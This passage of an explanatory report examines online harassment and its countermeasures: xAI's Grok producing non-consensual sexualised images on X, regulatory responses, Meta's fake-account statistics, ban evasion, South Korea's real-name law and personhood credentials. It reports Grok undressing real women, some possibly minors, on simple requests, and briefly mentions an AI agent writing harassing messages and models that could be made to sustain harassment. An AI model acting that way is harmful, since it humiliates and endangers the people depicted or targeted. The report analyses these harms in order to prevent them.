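Ban evasion hardly mattered here. Even if a banned user never came back, the target was no safer, because Grok would generate the same kind of images for the next person who asked. Grok's own account posted the images, and X was unlikely to ban it.

Unlike OpenAI in the Chinese campaign, xAI could see the whole process because it owned both X and Grok. It handled the original photograph, the request, the altered image and the reply that delivered it, and could have stopped the abuse at any of those points. AI Forensics adds that simple requests worked without any need to trick the model, which makes it hard for xAI to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

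The company also had a commercial reason to hesitate. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in X's history, though he did not mention the images. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

### The restrictions and what still got through

On 9 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers (Conger and colleagues give the date as 8 January). According to DW, X did this to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. AI Forensics found that verified users requested 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had continued as before and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have dropped by 78%.

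The New York Times found a significant drop in sexualised images after Grok's image generation was limited. But paying users could still use Grok to undress strangers in images, and anyone could do so for free on its website, as Futurism pointed out. Lawmakers and victims called the change "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*).

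On 14 January X announced two further restrictions. The first barred Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. In places where such images are illegal, the second blocked all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, whether through Grok's account or the version of Grok built into X. A day later The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the editing block was not yet working.

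Tests on X nevertheless found a large improvement. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of the images it sampled in late December, but in less than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Some safeguards were therefore probably in place before X announced them. The New York Times reported on 22 January that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block seems to have depended more on the garment than on what the user was trying to do to the woman.

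The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who may have been minors. On 20 January it reported that Grok could still sexualise pictures of people. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still produced such images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

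X says it has "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. In April, after an NBC report, it said it prohibited users from using its tools to make explicit deepfakes without consent or to undress real people. WIRED later found sexualised videos of well-known women, including the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The videos soon disappeared from the site, but the prohibition had evidently not stopped the model from making them.

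Deleting images worked poorly too. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, and some that X had removed from posts were still available at their direct web addresses. Apple and Google could have put pressure on xAI by removing the Grok app from their stores, as they had done with other "nudifying" apps, but Engadget reported in late January that neither had removed it.

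### Laws for platforms and laws for models

Britain's Online Safety Act allowed Ofcom to investigate how Grok's images spread on X, but not to investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if users can share them with one another on the service, if they come from a search, or if they are pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages.

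Ofcom's case against X was still open in late 2026. Ofcom had narrowed it on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content and complaints but had not yet issued a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a separate investigation into X and xAI in February, which includes how xAI developed Grok.

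Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in Britain, and since 6 February it has also been unlawful to create one or ask for one. Users can now be held responsible even if the image never reaches a platform, but the police still have to identify them.

The European Commission opened its own inquiry on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle's commentary appeared. X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that a platform should not be able to leave a built-in service out of its risk reports. Even if the Commission agrees, the Act does not currently cover Grok's own website and apps, according to AI Forensics.

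A newer European law applies to the AI system itself. The AI Act has banned "nudification" tools since 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). The ban covers systems sold for making sexual or intimate images without consent, and systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). The second category matters more for a general chatbot like Grok. A company can no longer satisfy the law by restricting the chatbot on its social network while leaving the website open. Regulators still have to decide which measures are reasonable, and whether a picture of someone in a swimsuit counts as intimate.

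Other governments moved faster. France began an investigation on 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Blocking the whole service immediately stopped abuse through Grok, but it also stopped all legitimate use.

### What a provider can do before an image exists

The most direct control is for the provider to refuse. It can check the request, the uploaded photograph and the finished image, and withhold the result if any of them breaks a rule. Deciding what the rule should cover is harder, as the leotards showed. AI Forensics gives the example of an image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. This may be as degrading to her as being shown in a bikini, but a nudity filter would allow it.

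A model also cannot determine from a request whether the person pictured has consented. A woman who wants to try a swimsuit on her own photograph may send the same request as a stranger who wants to embarrass her. X did have a useful clue, because 97.5% of replies that tagged Grok were to another person's post. That figure covers questions as well as image requests, but it suggests that Grok should edit a photograph only for the account that posted it. People could still have reposted a copy and asked Grok to edit that, but such a rule would have protected the original thread without requiring Grok to judge clothing.

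A provider can also **remove a feature**. If Grok could not edit photographs of people at all, nobody could get round the restriction by asking for a different garment. People who want to restore an old family picture or change a background would lose the feature too. X could have removed it for a few weeks while it built a more precise restriction.

A limit of a few images a day per user would have affected hardly anyone, because users averaged only 2.4 images each over eight days. A limit on how many times Grok would alter the same person's picture, or reply under the same post, would have helped a target however many people were making requests. The company could also have set an overall threshold that paused image editing for review when demand rose suddenly. A fourteenfold increase should have triggered almost any such threshold.

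Providers can **mark outputs** so that people and software can recognise them as artificial. EU rules have required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Marks are useful when people might mistake a fake picture for a real one, and they can help platforms find copies. They would have done little for the women on X. Viewers already knew the pictures were fake because Grok's own account posted them, and the pictures were still humiliating.

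These controls don't affect other models. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. They found manipulated images still online for only eight. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudifying tool beside their name, biography or portrait. Most of this material is on small sites, often outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues want the new ban to cover pages that link to nudifying tools and the misuse of open-weight models.

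They also want regulators to judge success by prevention instead of removals. Britain and the United States now require platforms to take down such images within 48 hours, but the target still has to find the picture and report it. During the surge on X, Grok posted an average of about 340 images a minute.

### Why text is harder to stop

A forbidden image is often recognisable by itself. If an edit removes the clothes from someone in an uploaded photograph, a filter can detect this without knowing who that person or the user is, or what has happened between them. Some text is equally clear, such as a death threat or a racial slur aimed at a named person, and a model can refuse to write it.

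Most harassing messages are more ambiguous. "Saw you on the 8.15 again" is lawful, and a friend might send it. If a stranger sent it to the councillor every weekday for a month, it would frighten her. A single request for the sentence gives a model no reason to refuse, and a model that refused all such sentences would be useless for ordinary correspondence. A 2025 benchmark found that two models of the time could be made to sustain harassment over several turns.

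A provider has to look at a user's requests together to catch such a pattern. It could watch for repeated messages to the same person, or notice that the user has pasted in a reply asking them to stop. But landlords, colleagues and divorcing couples also write to the same person repeatedly, sometimes angrily, and the provider would have to keep and analyse private conversations to tell them apart from harassers. It would also miss anyone who spread the requests over several models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. The company whose model wrote the messages usually can't see how many the councillor received or whether she ever answered, but the platform that delivers them can.

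## Meta's enforcement figures: what removal counts show

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could work out how many accounts have contacted the councillor and how many of those it has banned, but the figures it publishes are totals for a whole platform. The largest are for fake accounts. In its report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta said it took action against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of daily active people (those who use the service on a given day) in the third quarter and about 5% in the fourth.

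Meta (2026) told a committee of British MPs that its systems had found 99.9% of the fourth-quarter fake accounts before any user reported them. The quarterly total of fake accounts had recently varied between 687 million in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024. The overview of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, discusses changes in nudity and violent content but gives no figures for fake accounts.

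### What each figure leaves out

The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines fake accounts to include those created with malicious intent to break Meta's rules and personal profiles that represent a business, an organisation or something non-human, such as a pet. The fake account figures therefore exclude much harassment by individuals, such as threats that a man sends from an account in his own name.

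The number of accounts Meta acted against also excludes the millions of sign-ups it blocks each day, but it includes accounts that Meta caught within minutes of their creation, many of which probably reached almost no one.

This total depends on how quickly operators replace their accounts as well as on how many they run. Suppose an operator always keeps 100 accounts working. If each lasts 30 days, the platform removes about 300 of them in a 90-day quarter. If detection improves and each lasts one day, the platform removes 9,000, although the operator still has 100 working. At the earlier price of $0.30 per account, the operator's bill rises from $90 to $2,700, so the higher count reflects a real improvement. But the platform would also remove 9,000 if accounts still lasted 30 days and the operator ran 3,000 at once. The count would drop to zero if the platform blocked every sign-up, which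 would be the best outcome for the targets.

The jump from 692 million to 1.1 billion could therefore mean more attacks, better detection or both. Meta expects the number to vary because attackers are unpredictable. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* reports annual totals, added up by the advertising trade group VAB, of 2.62 billion fake accounts for 2023, 4.33 billion for 2024 and 3.50 billion for 2025. VAB argues that Meta tolerates many violations before it acts and that Facebook should have banned far more accounts, so the same totals can be used as evidence of either vigilance or leniency.

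Prevalence is a better guide to what users may encounter because it estimates how many fake accounts remain. Its rise from 4% to 5% suggests that more of them were active at the end of 2025, despite the extra removals. But both figures are rounded, and such estimates can change when the method changes. In the third quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this largely to changes in reviewers' training and working methods, which affected how they labelled the samples used for the estimate.

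The 99.9% is a proactive rate, the share of penalised accounts that Meta found before anyone reported them. The remaining 0.1% of the 1.1 billion accounts is about 1.1 million. The rate leaves out fake accounts that nobody caught. A platform that found and removed 999 fake accounts itself, removed one more after a complaint and missed 10,000 would also score 99.9%. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues avoided this problem by buying engagement, so they knew which accounts to look for.

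The rate also mostly reflects mass-produced accounts that software can recognise immediately. Meta could have missed every account that harassed the councillor, even if there were several hundred, and the published figure would still be 99.9%.

### Half a million accounts that did nothing

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes individual networks in more detail. One consisted of about 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had posted little or nothing and made few connections. Meta thinks the operator was storing them to use in scams later, when they would look old and legitimate.

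Most detectors classify an account by its actions or its connections. SynchroTrap compares actions and SybilRank uses friendships, so both have little data on a dormant account. Meta found this network partly through information available at registration and partly through the names. The operator's software had created accounts in bursts and generated Hindi names without regard for how the language works. Some names were a single consonant repeated several times, which Meta compares to calling someone "SSSSS KKKKK".

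This gives some support to the waiting periods that Twitch channels use, which give a platform time to find idle accounts. But an operator can easily correct a naming mistake, especially once Meta has published it. The registration signals, most of which Meta does not describe, will probably stay useful longer.

A stockpile like this would barely affect Meta's headline figures. An estimate based on daily active people mostly leaves out idle accounts, and 575,000 is about 0.05% of the fake accounts Meta acted against in the last quarter of 2025. The stockpile may not have been worth much either, since ready-made accounts cost 1 to 12 euro cents on most platforms, which would put its total price at roughly €6,000 to €69,000.

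Meta suspects that one group was making the accounts for another to use, though it can't rule out that a single group did both. A supplier like this could sell a few hundred accounts to a harasser as easily as to a fraudster, but Meta links these accounts only to fraud and names no buyers.

Another network in the report was much easier to recognise from its behaviour. It had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages (Facebook's public profiles for businesses and groups), which used AI-generated pictures to lure people into a fake prize draw. A few devices controlled a very large number of the accounts, and the posts contained coded strings that the operators apparently used to track their campaigns. Meta notes that users may never report such posts because they look like ordinary junk.

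### Disruption and displacement

The threat report's general conclusion is that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." Its clearest example is Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert influence campaign on Meta's platforms. Doppelganger suddenly stopped early in 2026 but returned a month later with the same tactics, and the organisations behind it were also running smaller campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Spyware companies that had faced sanctions or lawsuits reappeared under new names. Scam operations declined in some countries and surfaced in others, which Meta attributes to enforcement pressure on the syndicates behind them.

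These groups are well funded and have a strong reason to continue. Meta writes about them partly because they keep coming back, and an operator who gave up after one ban would not appear in a threat report. The conclusion therefore applies better to the Chinese police units described earlier than to a stranger with a grudge, who may find creating a second or third account too much trouble.

Meta argues that disruption still raises operators' costs, and that it works best when several companies act together. In May 2026 it joined the US Department of Justice, the Thai police and other companies in an operation against scam centres. Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and groups before and during the operation. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze more than $3 million, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits, and the Thai police arrested 63 people. A scammer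 can replace an account in minutes but can't replace frozen money as quickly, and an arrest stops the person as well as the account. Few people who receive abuse from a stranger can expect an operation on that scale.

### Why an accurate detector still flags real people

Platforms could remove more accounts by acting on weaker evidence, but they would also ban more innocent people. The number of innocent people banned depends on both the detector and the share of accounts that are fake. Suppose that 5% of accounts are fake, and a detector flags 99% of the fakes and 1% of the real accounts. Out of 100,000 accounts, it flags 4,950 fakes and 950 real ones. About 16% of the flagged accounts belong to real people, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of each group.

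The table shows the same invented detector applied to three groups of 100,000 accounts. In the last row, the detector looks for people who have returned after a ban, and "real" means everyone else.

| Group searched | Fakes or evaders flagged | Real accounts flagged | Real share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts, half of them fake | 49,500 | 500 | 1% |
| Existing accounts, 5% fake | 4,950 | 950 | 16% |
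| Existing accounts, 0.1% run by ban evaders | 99 | 999 | 91% |

The detector's flags are mostly right at registration because so many new accounts are fake. Among established accounts, most of the fakes are already gone, so a larger share of its flags are mistakes, and the people affected have more to lose. Ban evasion might be so rare that almost every flag for it would be wrong.

To reduce the 16% to 1%, the detector would have to flag no more than about one real account in 1,900. On a platform with a billion real accounts, that rate would still flag more than 500,000 of them. Platforms can reduce the harm by checking flagged accounts and banning them only when the evidence is strong. PPC Land reports that Meta requires 95% certainty before it bans an advertiser. Such a threshold protects honest advertisers, but it also lets dishonest ones keep advertising until Meta has enough evidence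 to meet it.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal on Facebook and Instagram, where they had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, accusing her of fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, retells her case from a New York Times investigation. She would have had to rebuild her audience on a new account.

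Meta also deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the Times intervened. Her case is an unusually harsh example of the weakness of account-level enforcement, because the ban punished the owner, while the hackers lost only accounts they had stolen.

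More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. In March, Meta said it would give AI more power over bans and appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including some who did this work. The petition is good evidence that many users feel they have nobody to turn to, but not of how many bans were wrong, since people who broke the rules can sign it too.

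A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, those cases are poor evidence against the new tools. But software that made 13% fewer mistakes per decision and twice as many decisions would still make 74% more mistakes in total. An automated appeal may also repeat the error behind the ban, particularly if both systems learned from similar examples.

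Meta does publish one measure of its mistakes, enforcement precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025 it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and by the end of June 2026 it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta also said of the 2025 quarter that less than 0.1% of all content was removed by mistake. Both descriptions are correct, but the 0.1% figure is a share of everything people posted, most of which nobody had considered removing.

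Meta defined precision for removed content, such as posts and comments. On its page about the method, Meta says the measure covers most enforcement actions under its Community Standards, and that it is working to represent every part of its platforms adequately. We can't conclude from this that 9% of account bans are wrong. A 9% error rate among the 1.1 billion fake accounts would mean about 100 million mistaken bans in a quarter, and there is no evidence of anything like that. The error rate may well be much lower for accounts deleted minutes after they opened, and it could be higher for accounts as old as Rodney's.

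The trend is also hard to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce them in January 2025. Meta introduced other changes at the same time that were meant to allow more speech, so some of the improvement may have come from removing less. Late that year, a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". Meta doesn't say how long that period was or how many people were affected.

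People banned under a rule that Meta has since dropped may have a better chance of getting their accounts back. In December 2025, Meta said it would keep reviewing banned accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads to make sure it was not enforcing policies that no longer existed.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has also taken up the subject. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes this as the Board's first review of how the company disables accounts. A review of the general approach could help many more people than a ruling on one case, if Meta follows the advice. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations and had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them. That share includes recommendations Meta agreed only to explore, and a commitment to explore human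 review of appeals would not have helped Hanson.

### Comparing platforms

TikTok's American business counts differently from Meta. It removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and stopped nearly 65 million spam accounts from being created, according to *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026). Under Meta's method, only the 14 million removals would count, so TikTok's combined total of about 79 million isn't comparable with Meta's 1.1 billion, even after adjusting for the number of users.

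X's August 2026 announcement of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts covered a single network, so it doesn't measure enforcement across the platform. Reddit's 2020 figure, that volunteer moderators identified only 10% of ban evaders, is closer to what a target of harassment needs to know. But it measures how well moderators recognised evaders, not how many people had come back or whom they contacted.

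The EU's Digital Services Act makes some figures easier to compare. It requires online platforms, apart from the smallest, to report how many complaints they received about their moderation decisions and how many decisions they reversed. They must also report separately how many users they suspended for frequently posting manifestly illegal content and how many for frequently filing manifestly unfounded reports. The last number could show whether a platform ever penalises mass reporting, but not how many people lost their accounts because the platform acted on false reports.

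Under the same Act, Meta (2025) reports that when authorities order Facebook to provide information about an individual user, it checks that the order is legally valid and hands over only narrowly tailored information. These orders matter to targets of harassment because they are one of the few ways to identify who operates an account. Governments worldwide made 374,516 requests for Meta's user data in the first half of 2025, but that total covers every kind of investigation and does not show how many harassers the police identified.

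### The missing measures

On 4 December 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it had worked with law enforcement to remove over 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months. Sextortion means threatening to share someone's sexual images unless they pay or do as they are told, so these accounts are much closer to harassment than most of the billion fakes. But the number of accounts gives little idea of the number of victims, because one account may have threatened dozens of people and several accounts may have contacted the same person.

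Removal counts also don't show how many banned users return. In October 2026, Meta said it had strengthened its detection of banned users trying to open new accounts, as part of its work on child safety, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). Nobody outside Meta can judge whether the change helped without knowing how often banned users returned before and after it.

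Removal counts can even make the worse platform look better. Suppose two platforms each ban 100 people for harassment. On the first, 20 come back and send five more abusive messages each before they are banned again. On the second, 80 come back and send 50 each before their second ban. The second platform reports more bans, 180 compared with 120, although its users received 4,000 further abusive messages and the first platform's users received 100.

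A platform could measure this by taking a random sample of accounts it had banned for harassment and using the device and network records it already holds to look for new accounts from the same users over the next 90 days. It could then publish the share of users who returned and the median time they took. Niverthi and colleagues did something similar for Wikipedia. Publishing only these figures would not reveal who had returned, but the platform would still be linking accounts that some people have good reason to keep separate.

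However, a platform can count only the banned users it recognises when they return. If it got better at recognising them, it would report a higher rate of return and might look worse than a competitor that had hardly tried. Platforms would therefore have reason to search badly, or not at all, unless an outside auditor checked the method.

Counting the abuse that each target receives avoids this difficulty, because the count doesn't depend on who sent the messages or whether the platform can connect them. The platform could follow a sample of people who had reported harassment and count the abusive messages that reached each of them from any account over the next month. It would need to publish the worst cases as well as the average. If 8,000 of every ten million views are abusive, prevalence is 0.08% whether 8,000 people each see one abusive message or 20 people each see 400.

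To do some of that counting, a platform would have to ask targets such as the councillor. It can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, and a reviewer who sees "Saw you on the 8.15 again" may not recognise it as abuse.

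## South Korea's real-name law

A ban would be much harder to evade if the platform knew who was behind every account. From July 2007 to August 2012, South Korea required its largest websites to verify users' identities before letting them post publicly, although most sites still let users appear under a nickname.

### What the law required

The law followed several cases of mass abuse. In 2005, a young woman did not clean up after her dog on the subway, and someone posted her photograph online. Strangers attacked her and published her name, age and school. The police could not catch them because they had posted anonymously, according to *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System* (Kim, 2007). Most internet users had opposed a real-name rule in 2003, but this case changed many minds. A series of celebrity suicides, allegedly prompted by malicious comments, also built support, according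 to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012).

According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2012), the real-name rule at first covered news sites with at least 200,000 daily users, and portals and sites for user-generated content with at least 300,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 in 2008 to 153 in 2009.

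Most sites paid credit-rating agencies to verify users' identities. The agencies checked a user's name along with a mobile phone number, a credit card number or, most often, a resident registration number, the national identity number. The site had to keep the record until six months after the post came down, or indefinitely if the post stayed up. A site that ignored an order to comply could be fined up to 30 million won (about $30,000).

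The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, exempted blogs, members-only sites and social networks because it considered them private. The rule also applied only to public posts, so it would have done little to protect someone like the councillor, whose abuser wrote to her directly.

### Whether abuse fell

The two largest portals, Naver and Daum, began checking identities on 1 July 2007. Later that month, abusive comments about 23 Koreans kidnapped in Afghanistan flooded the portals. A Daum spokeswoman said that the checks had "hardly worked", while a ministry official said that the number of nasty posts had "plummeted".

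The regulator found that malicious comments made up 13.9% of messages on the sites it observed in 2007, and that the figure fell by 0.9 in 2008, according to The Mary Sue's *South Korean Real Name Policy Proved Ineffective*. If that means percentage points, the share fell by about one-fifteenth. A before-and-after count can't show whether the law caused the drop.

Cho and Kim made a better comparison in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012). They studied a political forum on a large portal, where people used nicknames, and a newspaper's forum, which already displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words before and after the law took effect, and before and after the equivalent date in 2006.

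| Forum and period | Posts with swear words, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Portal, 60 days | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal, 60 days, in 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Portal, six months | 5.58% | 3.26% |
| Newspaper, 60 days | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Newspaper, six months | 5.18% | 4.98% |

On the portal, the share of posts with swear words fell by 28% in the first 60 days and by 42% over six months. The share had risen in 2006, and it barely changed on the newspaper forum, where the law made little difference to how identifiable people were. This is the best evidence that the law reduced abuse, though it comes from one forum and ends after six months.

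However, the amount of abuse did not fall for long. The number of posts on the portal dropped by about 10% in the first 60 days, but over six months it more than doubled, from 18,269 to 44,473 a month. Posts with swear words rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month, even though their share had fallen, so someone under attack on the forum could have received more abuse after the law than before it. Cho and Kim think political events affected the number of posts more than the law did, and South Korea elected a president that December.

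Most of the improvement came from people who posted more than 15 times a month. In the first 60 days, the share of their posts with swear words halved, from 2.1% to 1.0%. Among people who posted only once a month, it fell from 19% to 16%.

But the people who had been swearing did not generally stop. Of those who swore on the portal in the month before the law, 31.7% did so again in the month after it, compared with 30.2% in 2006. They may have sworn less often. One of the paper's regressions compares heavy users in 2007 with users of all kinds in 2006, and seems to show that heavy users became more likely to swear again. People who post more have more chances to swear, so this result is weak evidence of the law's effect.

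*An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010) studied another well-known community site. The number of posts, replies and participants fell after the law. Slander and swearing became less common only in replies to abusive posts, not in other replies or in the posts that started discussions. The law seems to have discouraged retaliation more than unprovoked attacks, which are what most targets of harassment face. Cho and Kim note that the study covered only ten days on either side of the change.

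A later comparison found more abuse on sites that checked identities. By April 2012 the government had said it would drop the law, and many sites had stopped complying. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, examined 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during that month's election campaign. Abusive words appeared in 18.1% of comments on the five sites that still checked identities and 11.5% on the others. Among people who wrote at least ten comments, the figures were 18.5% and 7.2%.

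The checks probably did not make people ruder. Cho and Kwon assume that sites kept or dropped the checks more or less at random, but a site with a history of abuse may have had more reason to keep them. There were also only 71 heavy commenters on the sites that checked and 94 on the rest. The study is therefore weak evidence of harm, but it gives no sign that the benefit seen in 2007 had lasted.

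Cho and Kwon also found less abuse from commenters who logged in through a social network, which let readers see their profiles, than from other commenters (10.7% compared with 17.0%). Being visible to other readers may restrain people more than being traceable by the police. But these users chose to show their profiles, and people who intend to be abusive would probably choose not to.

### Ways around the law

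The law was hard to apply to foreign companies. In 2009 YouTube turned off uploads for users whose country setting was Korea instead of introducing identity checks, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023). Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) reports that Facebook and Twitter were exempt, while the Korean social network Cyworld had to comply.

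Some Koreans moved their email and discussions to foreign services, a practice known as "cyber asylum". Han and Kim (2011), in *인터넷실명제와 우회로의 선택* (a study of ways around the real-name system), judge that few people did this, mostly government critics and very active forum users. Others would have had to give up familiar services and the reputations they had built there.

Websites found an easier way to avoid the law, by taking comments through social network accounts, which were exempt. In April 2010 the regulator told the technology news site Bloter.net that the law now applied to it. Bloter.net closed its comment board and three months later brought comments back through these accounts. By March 2011 about 110 sites had adopted similar systems, including some run by public bodies and politicians. The regulator decided not to apply the law to them for the time being.

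### The 2011 breach

In July 2011, hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran Cyworld and the portal Nate. AP's *SKorea* (2011) reported that they had stolen the personal information of about 35 million users, in a country of about 49 million people. The company had calculated that figure by adding up the users of both sites and removing the overlap, and told The Korea Times that it was not sure how many of those users the hack had affected.

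The stolen data included names, usernames, email addresses, phone numbers, passwords and resident registration numbers. SK Communications had encoded the passwords and registration numbers, which gave them some protection. The names, usernames and phone numbers may have mattered more to anyone hiding from a harasser. A woman who posted under a nickname to avoid a violent former partner relied on the site to keep its records secret. After the theft, anyone with the data could look up her nickname and find her name and phone number.

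The law was only partly to blame. Cho and Kim point out that most large Korean sites already checked identities at registration before 2007, so SK Communications might well have held much of this information anyway. But the law required sites to keep such records, which made it harder for a cautious company to delete them. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* reports that the following month the government reaffirmed its plan to abolish the rule.

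### Why the court struck it down

All eight Constitutional Court judges ruled the law unconstitutional on 23 August 2012, before the government had abolished it. They accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a suitable means, but held that the law restricted anonymous speech and people's control over their personal data far more than necessary.

The judges reasoned that the police could already trace many abusers through IP addresses, and that victims could have posts removed or sue for damages. They objected that the law treated every user as a potential wrongdoer, and that people unsure of what was illegal might not post at all. Foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number were in effect shut out. The judges also cited the risk that the records would leak or that the authorities would use them for other purposes.

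The judges found little benefit to weigh against these drawbacks. Users could go to foreign sites, and the regulator's own research contained no evidence that defamatory and insulting posts had fallen significantly. Hwang (2013), a law professor at Hongik University, considers this lack of evidence one of the decisive reasons for the ruling.

Some identity checks remained in South Korea. Most websites could no longer collect registration numbers, but mobile phone companies still required them, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013* (2013). The court struck down a separate rule for election comments in January 2021, but in 2022 it upheld identity checks on public bodies' message boards by five votes to four, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. Malicious comments have also sustained interest in a wider law. Asia Economy's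 *Can We Reduce 'Akple'?* found considerable support for a milder version, including from a student who had been a target of such comments.

### What the law would do to automated abuse

The Korean law was meant to make people think before they posted, because the police could find them. That deters only people who fear being found. The operators who attacked Hui Bo appear to have worked for the police, and had little reason to fear a complaint from abroad. MJ Rathbun's operator claimed not to have read the agent's article before it appeared, in which case a warning could not have made them reconsider the wording. Having their name on file might still have persuaded them to supervise the agent more closely.

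The evaluations also measured abuse by counting offensive words. A language model can write a frightening message without any of them, so a fall in their use would not show that targets were safer.

Tying accounts to identities could also make it harder to harass people with many accounts or to return after a ban, though none of these studies measured this. The Korean law did not limit how many accounts a person could hold, but a site that knows who owns each account can. With a limit of three accounts per person, the largest recorded Twitch raid, which used 222 accounts, would have needed 74 identities, and the median raid would have needed 11. The site could also ban a person from all three accounts at once and refuse to open another, so a lone harasser using their own identity could not easily return.

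An operator could still return by using other people's identities. Replacing an account would then cost the price of a stolen or borrowed identity divided by the number of accounts that identity allows. The law professor Keechang Kim notes that the election rule checked only whether a name and registration number matched, so any real person's details would pass. The Constitutional Court found the same weakness in the 2007 law. A breach as large as the one in 2011 could supply far more than 74 identities if the thieves could decode the registration numbers.

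If a harasser used a stolen identity, the police would trace the abuse to someone who had nothing to do with it, and a ban would keep that person off the site. Stronger checks, such as comparing a face with an identity document, would make impersonation harder but create more sensitive records to steal.

Even a secure register would be dangerous for people whose harasser works for the state. A pseudonym can't protect a Chinese dissident from the police if they can ask the website for the real name. Displaying names to everyone would expose people to ordinary harassers too. MIT Media Lab's *The Real Name Fallacy* argues from thirty years of experiments that requiring real names does not reliably improve people's behaviour, and can increase discrimination and harassment. To avoid these risks while limiting accounts per person, a site would need proof that each user is a distinct person without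 learning who they are.

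## Proof of personhood: one account per human

A personhood credential, a digital certificate usually kept on a phone, is meant to provide that proof. It shows a website that its holder is a real person without showing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for it. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and the holder's use of it must be untraceable from one website to the next. The idea is close to the single pseudonym per community that Friedman and Resnick preferred in 2001. The paper argues for a type of system but does not test one, and the companies in its scenarios are invented.

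### From enrolment to a ban

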